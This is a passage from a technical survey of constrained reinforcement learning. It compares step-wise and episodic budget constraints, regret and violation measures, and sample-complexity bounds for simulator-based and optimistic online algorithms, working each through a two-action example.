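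Step-wise constraints limit the cost of each decision. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as applications where such limits should hold even during training. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026), an action is safe only if its mean cost is at most κ and every state it might lead to also has a safe action. A low-cost action is therefore unsafe if it might lead to a state where every action's mean cost exceeds κ. The algorithm may still choose unsafe actions while it learns, and the paper bounds the sum of the excesses [c(s, a) − κ]₊ over all steps.

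With κ = 0.3, each choice of fast in the two-action example exceeds the budget by 0.7. The policy that chooses fast with probability 0.3, which is optimal under the average budget, now accumulates an expected excess of 0.3 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 210 over 1,000 episodes. The benchmark also changes, because the best policy without any excess earns 0, so regret figures for the two kinds of constraint are not comparable.

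If κ = b/H, a learner that never exceeds κ at any step also stays within the budget in every episode, so its positive violation is zero and its signed violation is at most zero. None of these implications holds in reverse. The stronger guarantees also need stronger assumptions because, as Müller and colleagues point out, a learner that knows nothing about the costs and transitions cannot tell that an action is unsafe without trying it. Algorithms that avoid violations from the first episode therefore usually start from a known safe policy or known safe actions.

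### From regret to sample complexity

A bound on regret and signed violation is enough to produce a good final policy if that policy may be a mixture. Let π̄ be the mixture that gives each of the K policies the same weight. Its expected reward and cost are then the averages over these policies, so

R* − R(π̄) = (signed regret) / K

C(π̄) − b = (signed violation) / K

If both sums are at most M√K for some number M, both errors are at most M/√K. This bound falls to ε once K reaches M²/ε², and π̄ then satisfies relaxed feasibility. Liu, Li and Yang use this conversion to turn a regret bound of order √(SAH³K) into a sample complexity of order SAH³/ε² episodes. Cancellation between episodes is harmless here because π̄ averages over them. For the learner with 300 fast and 700 safe episodes, π̄ chooses fast with probability 0.3, which is optimal.

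The number of episodes needed depends strongly on the exponent of K. A regret bound of M·K^0.9 also grows more slowly than K, but the same calculation gives K = (M/ε)¹⁰, so halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by 1,024 instead of 4.

A guarantee for the final policy also gives a regret bound, but usually a worse one. Suppose a learner needs N = M²/ε² episodes to find a policy with accuracy ε and then plays that policy for the remaining episodes. It loses at most H in each of the first N episodes and at most ε in each later one, so its regret is at most HM²/ε² + Kε. If the learner knows K in advance, it can choose ε proportional to K^(−1/3), which makes both terms grow as K^(2/3) instead of √K. The same calculation bounds the positive violation.

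*Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that neither kind of guarantee ensures that the learner eventually stops making mistakes. In the two-action example, a learner that plays "always fast" in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the optimal policy in all other episodes, has a positive violation of about 0.7√K. This grows more slowly than K, even though the learner keeps returning to "always fast" for ever. A learner with a relaxed guarantee at ε = 0.05 could settle on playing fast with probability 0.325 and stay 0.025 over budget for ever.

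In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) proposed a condition that rules out both. An algorithm is uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1−δ, simultaneously for every ε, the number of episodes with an error above ε is bounded by a function that grows at most polynomially in 1/ε. Only finitely many episodes then exceed any given error, so the policies converge to the optimum.

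The condition also implies a bound on regret. Suppose at most D/ε² episodes have an error above ε, for some constant D. If we sort the episodes from worst to best, the j-th has an error of at most √(D/j), because otherwise too many episodes would exceed that level. Summing over j = 1 to K gives at most 2√(DK). *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) extends the condition to CMDPs by counting budget violations as well as reward shortfalls. The resulting bounds cover positive violation, but for the proposed algorithm they grow faster than √K.

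### What it costs to check one finished policy

Checking whether a given policy stays within the budget is much simpler than finding a good one. Run the policy for n independent episodes and average their costs. If the total cost of each episode lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average understates the true expected cost by t or more:

Pr(average ≤ C(π) − t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

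For t = 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, n must be at least ln(20)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 14,979 episodes. This bound does not depend on the number of states, because the test treats each episode as a single draw from a distribution of costs.

An average of at most 0.29 then certifies, with 95% confidence, that the expected cost is at most 0.3. A policy whose true cost is exactly 0.3 is feasible but will almost always fail this test. A policy that chooses fast with probability 0.28 will almost always pass, but it earns 0.02 less reward. When a certificate is needed, it therefore helps to train with a slightly smaller budget than the one being certified.

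Several things change the number of episodes:

- If an episode's cost can be as high as H, the same absolute accuracy takes H² times as many episodes. For H = 10 that is 1.5 million.
- If all observed costs are zero, 299 episodes are enough to certify an expected cost of at most 0.01, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.
- If an engineer tests twenty policies and keeps one that passes, each needs about 30,000 episodes, because the 5% chance of error has to cover all twenty. Testing only the chosen policy on fresh episodes takes 15,000.

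On a real system, the test itself incurs costs. A 15,000-episode test of the policy that chooses fast with probability 0.28 includes about 4,200 fast episodes, all run before anyone has certified the policy.

The test checks whether π meets the budget, not whether its reward is near-optimal. The same method estimates R(π), but showing that π is within ε of the optimum also requires an upper bound on R*, which depends on policies that nobody has run. This is why the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy depends on the number of states and actions, while the number needed to certify that a given policy meets the budget does not.

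### Reading a published claim

The phrase "zero violation" can describe quite different results. In a comparison of ten online algorithms by Kitamura and colleagues, two have zero positive violation, so every learning episode is within the budget. A third has zero signed violation, which allows overshoots as long as undershoots make up for them. Liu, Li and Yang also claim zero violation in their strict setting, but for the mixture returned at the end. Before relying on such a claim, a reader should check:

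- Which violation does the theorem sum? If there is no positive part inside the sum, errors can cancel. Liu, Li and Yang define violation as [Σₖ (C(πₖ) − b)]₊, where the positive part applies only to the total, so this is still signed violation.
- What does the learner have to know in advance? Their algorithm takes the Slater constant ζ as an input and uses it to set the safety margin in the strict setting. Someone who doesn't know ζ would first have to estimate it or find a lower bound. Other algorithms need a known safe policy, and sometimes its exact cost.
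- Which policy does the guarantee cover? Liu, Li and Yang return a mixture of the policies from all K episodes. Their theorem does not cover the last of these on its own, and in the two-action example the last policy could be "always fast".

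## Counting samples with a simulator

Violations during learning harm nobody in a simulator, so the main quantity to minimize is the number of queries needed to return a policy that meets the chosen guarantee. For discounted problems with finitely many states, Vaswani and colleagues determined this number up to constants and logarithmic factors. Under relaxed feasibility, it is the same as without a constraint, but strict feasibility can make it thousands of times larger.

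### The algorithm

With the constraint written as a limit on cost, their algorithm has seven steps:

1. Query the simulator N times for each state-action pair, and estimate P(s′ | s, a) by the share of those queries that led to s′.
2. Add an independent random number between 0 and a small ω to each reward.
3. Replace the budget b with b′, which is slightly above b for relaxed feasibility and slightly below it for strict feasibility.
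4. Choose a cap U and a grid of multipliers 0, ε₁, 2ε₁, …, U. Start with λ₀ = 0.
5. In round t, solve the ordinary MDP that has the estimated transitions and the perturbed reward minus λₜ times the cost. Call the solution πₜ.
6. Compute the cost Ĉ(πₜ) under the estimated transitions, and set λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(Ĉ(πₜ) − b′), where η is the step size. If the result lies outside the range from 0 to U, move it to the nearer end, then round it to the grid.
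7. After T rounds, return the mixture that gives each of π₀, …, π_{T−1} the same weight.

All the sampling happens in the first step. The rounds reuse the estimates from that step, so they take computing time but no further samples. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the proof's settings for relaxed feasibility give about 26 million rounds.

### The multiplier update in the two-action example

Suppose the learner knows the two-action example exactly, so that it can leave out the perturbation, the grid, the cap and the shift in the budget. With a step size of 0.1, λ again rises by 0.07 or falls by 0.03 in each round:

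| Round | λ before the round | Best policy | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always fast | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.07 | Always fast | 0.14 |
| … | … | Always fast | … |
| 15 | 0.98 | Always fast | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.05 | Always safe | 1.02 |
| 17 | 1.02 | Always safe | 0.99 |
| 18 | 0.99 | Always fast | 1.06 |

The solver picks "always fast" in each of the first 15 rounds. After that, λ repeats a cycle of ten rounds, and the solver picks "always fast" in three of them. In one round of the cycle, λ is exactly 1 and all policies tie, but the count is three in ten whether the solver breaks the tie with fast or safe.

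The mixture chooses the fast action with probability 39% after 115 rounds, 31% after 1,015 and 30.1% after 10,015, so it approaches the optimum of 30%. No individual policy approaches that optimum, however long the algorithm runs.

Two short calculations show why the average comes out right in general. For the cost, each update adds at least η(C(πₜ) − b) to λ as long as λ stays below the cap. Adding up T updates and dividing by ηT gives

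average of C(πₜ) − b ≤ λ_T / (ηT)

In the example, λ is 1.05 at the end of each cycle, so the mixture is over budget by 10.5/T. This excess falls below 0.05 after about 215 rounds.

For the reward, πₜ is the best policy for the weight λₜ, and the constrained optimum costs at most b. So R* − R(πₜ) ≤ λₜ(b − C(πₜ)). Squaring the update bounds the right-hand side:

λₜ₊₁² ≤ λₜ² − 2ηλₜ(b − C(πₜ)) + η²(C(πₜ) − b)²

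If we add these inequalities over all rounds, the squares of the intermediate multipliers cancel. Since λ₀ = 0, the average shortfall in reward is at most η/2 times the largest value of (C(πₜ) − b)². In the example, this bound is 0.1/2 × 0.49 ≈ 0.025.

A smaller step therefore reduces the error in the reward but slows the correction of the cost. Vaswani and colleagues make η proportional to 1/√T, so both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√T. Their analysis also allows other ways of updating λ with similar regret bounds.

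### How high the multiplier may have to go

The cap U must be above λ*. With a cap of 0.5 in the two-action example, λ would rise to 0.5 and stay there, and every round would give "always fast".

The learner does not know λ*, but the Slater constant limits it. We saw earlier that λ* is at most the reward difference between the constrained optimum and the lowest-cost policy, divided by ζ. No two policies' rewards differ by more than 1/(1−γ), so

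λ* ≤ 1/((1−γ)ζ)

The algorithm needs this bound for the estimated problem, where sampling errors and the tighter budget can reduce the room below ζ. Vaswani and colleagues ensure that at least half of ζ remains. The perturbation raises rewards to at most 1+ω, so their bound is 2(1+ω)/((1−γ)ζ).

Under relaxed feasibility, ζ is not needed. Raising the budget by an amount of order ε creates slack of that order even if the original problem had none, which keeps λ* below a constant multiple of 1/((1−γ)ε).

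### What the perturbation and the grid are for

The random rewards and the grid of multipliers are there for the proof. Each πₜ depends on the estimated transitions, and the algorithm uses the same estimates to evaluate that policy's reward and cost. A policy that looks good because of lucky samples is more likely to be selected. The usual bounds on sampling error assume a policy fixed in advance, so they do not apply here.

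The learner could avoid this by estimating the whole transition table accurately enough to evaluate every policy at once. But Vaswani and colleagues point out that the resulting bound is larger by a factor of S, the number of states.

The proof instead shows that πₜ belongs to a short list of policies that does not depend on the samples from a given state-action pair (s, a). It builds the list by replacing that pair with a loop that always returns to s and gives a fixed reward u, then solving the modified MDP for a range of values of u. For one exact value of u, πₜ is optimal in the modified MDP. A nearby value from the range gives the same policy, provided that the best action in every state is better than the second best by a clear margin.

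The perturbation makes such a margin very likely, because random numbers almost never produce near-ties. The margin must exist for every λ the algorithm might use, and the grid limits those values to a finite number.

With 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the guaranteed margin is below 10⁻¹⁵. Such a small margin does little harm, because the number of samples depends on the margin only logarithmically. The perturbation changes a policy's total reward by at most ε/8 under relaxed feasibility.

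Liu and colleagues later showed that the perturbation and the grid are unnecessary. Their version of the algorithm combines any method that solves ordinary MDPs from samples with a method for estimating a policy's cost, and it achieves the same rates for finite problems. However, setting the cap requires knowing ζ, even under relaxed feasibility.

### Relaxed feasibility costs no more than an ordinary problem

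Under relaxed feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed is at most of the order

SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

This is the rate for an ordinary MDP. No algorithm can improve on it in general, because a CMDP whose budget never binds is an ordinary MDP.

The constraint adds so little to the sample count because the samples that determine rewards to within a fraction of ε determine costs equally well. The algorithm raises the cost limit from b to b′ = b + 3ε/8, so the true optimum still meets the limit if its cost is overestimated by up to 3ε/8. The returned policy's estimated cost can exceed b′ by ε/4 because the number of rounds is finite, and its true cost can be another 3ε/8 higher. Its true cost therefore exceeds b by at most 3ε/8 + ε/4 + 3ε/8 = ε.

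In the earlier example with 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gave 500,000 samples. For a 5% chance of failure, the proof's constants and logarithms multiply this by about 270,000, so the proof shows that roughly 140 billion samples are enough.

### Why strict feasibility costs more

A learner can achieve strict feasibility by leaving a safety margin below the budget, at some loss of reward. If it knows the relevant costs to within Δ and solves the estimated problem with budget b − Δ, the returned policy has a true cost of at most b, ignoring the error from the finite number of rounds.

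The true optimum may cost b and appear to cost b + Δ, so the estimated problem can be 2Δ tighter than the optimum requires. Since λ* is the rate at which the best reward falls as the budget tightens, the loss is at most 2Δλ*, where λ* belongs to the estimated problem with the tighter budget. Inserting the bound on λ* and leaving out the small ω gives

loss ≤ 2Δ × 2/((1−γ)ζ) = 4Δ/((1−γ)ζ)

To keep this within a fraction of ε, Δ must be on the order of ε(1−γ)ζ. Vaswani and colleagues use ε(1−γ)ζ/40 in their proof but ε(1−γ)ζ/20 in the theorem.

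The learner therefore has to estimate costs to within ε(1−γ)ζ instead of ε. Replacing ε by this smaller error in the ordinary rate gives the bound for strict feasibility:

SA / ((1−γ)³ (ε(1−γ)ζ)²) = SA / ((1−γ)⁵ ζ² ε²)

It exceeds the relaxed bound by a factor of 1/((1−γ)ζ)². For the same 100 states and 5 actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1:

| Slater constant ζ | Required order of cost accuracy | Strict bound divided by relaxed bound | Samples, before constants and logarithms |
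|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 50 million |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 5 billion |

In the first row, strict feasibility requires no extra samples because the constraint rules out no policies. A policy's total cost cannot exceed 10 when γ = 0.9, so ζ can be 10 only if every policy is within the budget.

The computing time grows even faster. For ζ = 1, the proof's settings require about 10 trillion rounds.

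Many problems need fewer samples than the formula gives, because the derivation uses ζ only to bound λ*, and λ* can be much smaller than that bound. In the two-action example, 1/ζ is 3.3 but λ* is 1, so tightening the budget by 0.05 lowers the reward by exactly 0.05. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.1, so the general bound on λ* is 100, but an engineer knows that near the limit an extra unit of budget never adds more than 5 units of reward. The margin can then be on the order of ε/5. By the same derivation, the strict bound is about 25 times the relaxed one instead of 10,000 times.

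Liu and colleagues find the same dependence on ζ without relying on a particular solver. If the errors in solving and evaluating ordinary MDPs are at most f on their scale, the relaxed version loses at most 4f in reward and exceeds the budget by at most 6f. The strict version never exceeds the budget, but its reward loss can reach 16f/((1−γ)ζ).

### Why no algorithm can avoid the extra samples

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that the strict bound is the best possible in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. They explain the idea with a choice between two actions. "Risky" has a total reward of 10 and a cost of b + 0.1, and "careful" has a reward of 0 and a cost of b − 0.1. The Slater constant is 0.1, and the best policy chooses each action half the time, for a reward of 5.

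Suppose the learner's estimates are exact except for the cost of careful, which it overestimates by 0.02. To keep its estimated cost within the budget, it has to choose careful with probability 0.1/0.18 ≈ 0.56. Its reward falls to 4.44, a loss 28 times the error in the cost. If it underestimates the cost by 0.02 instead, it chooses careful too rarely and exceeds the budget by 0.009.

The formal proof embeds this choice in a larger problem. From the starting state, a binary tree of deterministic moves leads to S + 1 gates. At each gate, the decision-maker can take a careful branch with no reward and a cost below the budget, or enter a rewarding state. The rewarding state gives a reward of 1 per step until the process leaves it, and its total cost is slightly above the budget. The best policy therefore mixes the two branches.

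Each action in a rewarding state has its own probability of staying there for another step. A longer stay increases the reward and lowers the cost, so the policy can enter that state more often without exceeding the budget. In the reference problem, gate 0 has a slightly higher staying probability than all the other gates. In each alternative problem, a single action at another gate has an even higher one. The learner has to determine whether any of the SA candidates is such an action.

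The difference in total cost between these actions and the direct difference in reward are both of order ε(1−γ)ζ. The learner could ignore both under relaxed feasibility, but under strict feasibility the budget turns the cost difference into a difference of order ε in the best achievable reward, as in the choice between risky and careful.

The number of samples follows from how many tosses it takes to tell two biased coins apart. If the outcomes have variance v and the biases differ by α, this takes on the order of v/α² tosses. In the hard problems, v is on the order of 1−γ because the process rarely drops out, and α is on the order of (1−γ)² × ε(1−γ)ζ. With γ = 0.9, ζ = 1 and ε = 1, v is about 0.1 and α about 0.001, so each action needs about 100,000 samples. The total for 500 actions is about 50 million, the same as in the table.

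The lower bound holds only for certain values of the parameters:

- γ must be close enough to 1, with 1−γ below roughly 1/log S. Otherwise, discounting would wipe out most of the reward on the way through the tree.
- ε and δ must be below thresholds that the theorem does not state explicitly. The construction needs ε to be at most a constant fraction of 1/(1−γ), so that the cost differences stay smaller than ζ.
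- ζ may be arbitrarily small, but at most a constant fraction of 1/(1−γ), because the costs of the two branches must lie on either side of the budget.

So the bound covers the hardest case, where the room within the budget is much smaller than the tolerated reward loss.

### Finding out how much room there is

The strict version of the algorithm needs ζ as an input, but a learner can estimate it first. Vaswani and colleagues do this by repeatedly solving an ordinary MDP for the lowest-cost policy, halving the error each time. They stop when the estimate of ζ is at least nine times the current error, which puts the estimate within 20% of the true value with high probability.

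This takes on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) samples. With the earlier numbers and ζ = 1, that is 500,000, or 1% of what the strict guarantee requires. The estimate never takes more samples than the guarantee as long as ε is at most 1/(1−γ). But if ζ is 0, the procedure will probably never stop, because the estimated room never clearly exceeds the error.

### Several constraints

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the analysis to d constraints, where the algorithm keeps one multiplier for each. Its sample bounds are larger than those for one constraint by a factor of d in the relaxed case and d³ in the strict case.

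The factor d comes from the grid. If each multiplier can take m values, there are mᵈ combinations, and the logarithm of mᵈ is proportional to d. An older bound by HasanzadeZonuzy and coworkers, cited by Buckley and colleagues, grows with just the logarithm of d but the square of the number of states. The newer bound is therefore better unless there are about as many constraints as states.

The factor d³ is probably larger than necessary. If one policy leaves room ζ in every budget, the argument for a single constraint limits the sum of all the multipliers to 1/((1−γ)ζ). Tightening all the budgets by Δ then reduces the reward by no more than tightening one would. Buckley and colleagues cite an older strict bound by Bai and colleagues that grows only in proportion to d but has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9, the older bound is smaller when there are four or more constraints.

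### Long-run averages

Some systems run indefinitely and have no natural discount factor. For these, Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, limit the long-run average cost per step. Two quantities replace the effective horizon. B bounds the expected time until the process settles into the states that it keeps revisiting. The bias span h measures how much the starting state can change the total reward or cost, apart from any difference in the long-run averages. The bounds are of the order

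SA(B + h)/ε² for relaxed feasibility

SA(B + h)/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility

Here ε and ζ refer to averages between 0 and 1. With 500 state-action pairs, B + h = 20, ε = 0.05 and ζ = 0.2, the formulas give 4 million and 100 million samples.

The algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ so close to 1 that discounted and long-run averages are nearly equal. For relaxed feasibility, 1−γ is ε/(16(B + h)), or about 0.00016 in this example. Substituting this into the bound for discounted averages, SA/((1−γ)ε²), would give a bound that grows as 1/ε³. Wei and colleagues avoid the extra 1/ε by assuming that B + h limits random fluctuations in future totals under every deterministic policy, not just good ones. The learner must also know B and h in advance, and strict feasibility requires a known lower bound on ζ as well.

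Their lower bounds confirm the factor 1/ζ². The bound involving h applies to any algorithm, but the one involving B applies only to algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often. An algorithm that concentrates its queries where they are most informative might therefore do better when B is large.

The output is again a mixture that selects one deterministic policy at the start, but here the system follows that policy forever. In a repeated version of the two-action example, the average cost across many systems would meet the budget of 0.3, but no single system would have an average cost of 0.3.

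### Can easier problems beat 1/ε²?

All of these bounds grow in proportion to 1/ε². In ordinary learning problems, a learner often needs fewer samples when the best policy is clearly better than the rest, because it can stop once it has identified that policy. This seems impossible in a CMDP. If the best policy chooses the fast action with probability 0.3, policies that choose it with probability 0.299 or 0.2999 are almost as good, so no gap separates the best policy from the others.

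Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, recover a gap by comparing only the corners of the linear programme's feasible set. Their algorithm first identifies an optimal corner, which determines which state-action pairs the policy uses and which budgets bind. A set of linear equations then gives the frequencies. The algorithm solves these equations again after each batch of samples, using the budget left over from earlier batches, so that later solutions compensate for earlier overshoots. The final policy averages all the solutions.

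With G for the gap between the optimal corner and the others, the number of samples is of the order of 1/(Gε), up to logarithmic factors, and the policy may exceed each budget by ε. The rate depends more heavily on everything else. Without constraints, the full bound is

S⁴A / ((1−γ)⁴ G ε)

With constraints, the bound also depends on how sensitive the linear equations are to small errors. Even ignoring that sensitivity, the bound is smaller than the ordinary SA/((1−γ)³ε²) only if ε is below G(1−γ)/S³. At γ = 0.9, this threshold is G divided by 10 million for 100 states and G divided by 1,250 for five states.

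When the costs are unknown, the faster rate also cannot hold with high probability for a single learning run. Suppose fast incurs a cost of 1 with an unknown probability of either 0.50 or 0.53, and ε = 0.01. With a budget of 0.3, an acceptable policy must choose fast with probability between 0.59 and 0.62 in the first case, and between about 0.556 and 0.585 in the second. These ranges do not overlap, so a learner that reliably returns an acceptable policy can also tell 0.50 from 0.53. If ε is ten times smaller, the learner must detect a difference ten times smaller, which takes a hundred times as many observations.

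A rate of 1/ε is therefore possible only for the error averaged over many learning runs, where overshoots in some runs offset undershoots in others. That may suit an operator who trains a separate policy for each of a thousand devices sharing one power budget. Someone who trains a single policy and must keep it within ε of its budget still needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε².

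## Learning online when some violation is allowed

When a learner has no simulator and the user tolerates some violation, the usual approach is optimism, which means acting as if the best case consistent with the data were true. The learner then either does well or collects data that correct the assumption.

### Optimism with a budget

In a constrained problem, the best case is a high reward and a low cost. An optimistic learner repeats four steps in every episode:

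1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from past episodes.
2. Raise each estimated reward and lower each estimated cost by a bonus, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n visits to the state-action pair.
3. Find the best policy within the budget for these adjusted estimates.
4. Play that policy for one episode and add the observations to the data.

Suppose the learner in the two-action example knows everything except the cost of fast, and uses a bonus of 1/√n after trying fast n times. It then assumes a cost of 1 − 1/√n and chooses fast with probability p = 0.3/(1 − 1/√n), or always if this exceeds 1:

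| Times the learner has tried fast | Assumed cost | Probability of fast | Excess over the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.303 | 0.003 |

This learner exceeds the budget in every episode because it always underestimates the cost. The excess p − 0.3 equals p/√n, so each try of fast adds about 1/√n to the total violation, and n tries add about 2√n. The total is about 35 over the first 1,000 episodes and 1,100 over the first million, so the average excess per episode falls from 0.035 to 0.001.

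A learner that raised the estimated cost instead would stay within the budget here, where it knows that the safe option has zero cost. Without that knowledge, it might initially estimate that every policy exceeds the budget.

### Why the true optimum stays feasible

Let R̃ₖ(π) and C̃ₖ(π) be the expected reward and cost of policy π under the optimistic estimates in episode k. Efroni and colleagues make the bonuses large enough that, with probability at least 1−δ, R̃ₖ(π) ≥ R(π) and C̃ₖ(π) ≤ C(π) for every policy in every episode. For the true optimum π*, this gives

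C̃ₖ(π*) ≤ C(π*) ≤ b

So π* is always among the policies that the learner may choose, and the estimated problem always has a solution. The policy πₖ that the learner does choose looks at least as good as π*, so R̃ₖ(πₖ) ≥ R̃ₖ(π*) ≥ R*. It also satisfies C̃ₖ(πₖ) ≤ b. Two inequalities follow:

R* − R(πₖ) ≤ R̃ₖ(πₖ) − R(πₖ)

C(πₖ) − b ≤ C(πₖ) − C̃ₖ(πₖ)

Each right-hand side is the error in the estimates for the policy the learner is about to play. Playing that policy gives more data on the states it visits and the actions it takes, which reduces the error.

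A rough count gives the rate. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, and K episodes make KH visits to them. If the n-th visit to a combination contributes an error of 1/√n, the errors add up to at most about 2√(SAH × KH). Errors in the transition probabilities also distort the estimate of everything that happens later in the episode. This multiplies the total by up to H√m, where m is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. Without the constant, the result is

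H√m × √(SAH²K) = √(SAmH⁴K)

Efroni and colleagues omit the factor A from this bound, probably by mistake. With one state and one step, the problem is a choice between A actions with unknown rewards, and no learner can guarantee regret below order √(AK).

### Four algorithms, two kinds of violation

Efroni and colleagues analyse four optimistic algorithms. One of them, OptCMDP, is optimistic about transitions as well as rewards and costs. If the data are compatible with a 5% to 15% chance of skidding, it plans with whichever value in that range looks best. It chooses the policy and the transitions together by solving one linear programme, which has a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and step. With 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, that is 2.5 million variables.

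OptCMDP-bonus plans with the estimated transitions and uses a larger bonus to cover their errors, which reduces the linear programme to 25,000 variables. Its guarantee is weaker, because large bonuses can push an estimated total far outside the possible range from 0 to H. Algorithms for ordinary MDPs cut off impossible values at each step of backward induction, but Efroni and colleagues found no way to do this in the linear programme. Their bound for OptCMDP-bonus therefore has an additional term, S²H⁴A(mH + S), that does not depend on K. With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and m = 100, this term is 5.5 × 10¹¹. The loss in one episode is at most 10, so the bound is uninformative for the first 55 billion episodes. The corresponding term for OptCMDP is about a million.

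The other two algorithms use a multiplier, λₖ, instead of linear programmes. OptDual-CMDP plays the best policy for the optimistic reward minus λₖ times the optimistic cost, then adjusts λₖ. OptPrimalDual-CMDP needs less computation per episode because it only shifts some probability towards actions that look better at the current λₖ.

In the table, G is √(SAmH⁴K), with the factor A restored, and ρ is the upper limit on λ* derived from a policy whose cost is below the budget. The bounds are for one constraint and omit logarithms and terms that do not grow with K.

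| Algorithm | Main computation in each episode | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Linear programme, S²AH variables | G, positive | G, positive |
| OptCMDP-bonus | Linear programme, SAH variables | G, positive | G, positive |
| OptDual-CMDP | Ordinary MDP with uncertain transitions | G + ρH√K, signed | (1 + 1/ρ)G, signed |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Evaluation and small update of one policy | G + (1 + ρ)H²√K, signed | (1 + 1/ρ)G + H²√K, signed |

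The first two algorithms assume only that some policy is feasible. The last two assume that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget, and they use ρ to set their step size.

Linear programming gives the stronger guarantee because it enforces C̃ₖ(πₖ) ≤ b in every episode. The excess C(πₖ) − b is then at most the estimation error C(πₖ) − C̃ₖ(πₖ). Because this error is never negative, the bound still holds when a negative excess is counted as zero, so the sum of the errors also bounds the positive violation.

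A dual method adds η(C̃ₖ(πₖ) − b) to the multiplier after each episode, so a limit on the multiplier limits only the running total of the differences between estimated cost and budget. Overshoots and undershoots cancel in this total, so the estimated cost of any single policy can exceed the budget.

The two-action example shows how much this matters, even for a learner that knows all the rewards and costs. A simulator-based algorithm can alternate between fast and safe policies while it computes, because it executes none of them. An online learner executes each one for an episode. With a step size of 0.1, the dual method plays "always fast" 315 times and "always safe" 700 times in the first 1,015 episodes. Its signed violation is then 10.5, but its positive violation is 220.5 and grows by about 0.21 per episode. The linear programme's solution is to choose fast with probability 0.3 in every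 episode, which makes both violations zero.

Efroni and colleagues suspected that the dual method's weaker guarantee was due to the method itself and not just their proof, and the example supports this. They left open whether other multiplier-based methods could do better. Müller and colleagues later proved a bound on positive violation for a regularised primal-dual method.

### Concave objectives and budgets shared across episodes

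In *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020) independently developed a similar optimistic algorithm based on linear programming. When transition probabilities are the same at every step, the mixture of its policies reaches accuracy ε after on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. It holds at every point during learning, so it remains valid if learning stops early.

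The method extends to objectives that are concave functions of the expected total reward and constraints that are convex functions of the expected total costs. For example, the operator of a power station may want its expected output to be as close as possible to 5 units, and so maximises −|R(π) − 5|. Raising the estimated reward is no longer optimistic if the estimate is already above 5. The planner therefore searches all reward and cost values within the range that the data allow and uses the most favourable ones. The problem remains convex in the occupancy measure.

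In their other extension, all K episodes draw on a single budget, and the learner has to stop when the budget runs out. The total it actually spends must stay within the budget with high probability. Because the limit applies to this total, low spending in some episodes can harmlessly offset high spending in others, as in the earlier case of 1,000 runs that share a budget of 300.

### Why standard proofs lose a factor of S

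For ordinary episodic MDPs, the best algorithms have regret of order √(SAH³K), and no algorithm can improve on that order in general. If an action can lead to any state, so that m = S, the bound for OptCMDP is larger by a factor of √(SH). With 100 states and 10 steps, that is a factor of about 32 in regret, or 1,000 in the number of episodes. Liu, Li and Yang tried to close this gap.

The factor S comes from how the proof converts errors in transition probabilities into errors in expected reward. Suppose an action leads to 100 equally likely states, and the learner has tried it 10,000 times. Each estimated probability is off by about 0.0008 on average, so the 100 errors add up to about 0.08. If later rewards can total 10, a proof that uses only this sum has to allow for an error of 0.8 in expected reward.

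The true error is usually much smaller, because errors in different probabilities partly cancel. If half of the states are worth 10 and the other half 0, the learner is estimating an average from 10,000 draws, with a typical error of 5/√10,000 = 0.05. This calculation assumes that the states' values do not depend on those draws, but the learner estimates the values from data too, so the proof has to separate the two sources of error.

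Liu, Li and Yang examine two ways of doing this for ordinary MDPs and explain why neither carries over directly:

- Azar, Osband and Munos compare the estimated values with those of the optimal policy, which do not depend on the data. Their argument needs this policy to be optimal from every state at every step. The constrained optimum is optimal only from the start of the episode, as the example with left and right states showed. Brantley and colleagues met the same obstacle and accepted an extra factor of √S in their regret bound.
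- Zhang and coworkers use the order of backward induction. The estimated values at step h+1 depend only on data from later steps, so once the proof fixes the visit counts, they are independent of the transitions observed at step h. A budget for the whole episode breaks this independence. Suppose the first part of a trip has an expected cost of 0.1 according to the data, and the driver then chooses between fast and safe. A budget of 0.3 leaves 0.2 for the later choice. If the estimate for the first part had been 0.2, only 0.1 would be left, so data from early steps affect later decisions.

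### Multipliers, doubling batches and variance

Liu, Li and Yang adapt the second approach. In each episode, their algorithm runs T rounds of the primal-dual method on its optimistic estimates and plays the mixture of the T resulting policies. With the multiplier λ fixed, each round is meant to be an ordinary MDP problem, which the learner can solve backwards from the last step. Data from early steps can then affect later decisions only through λ.

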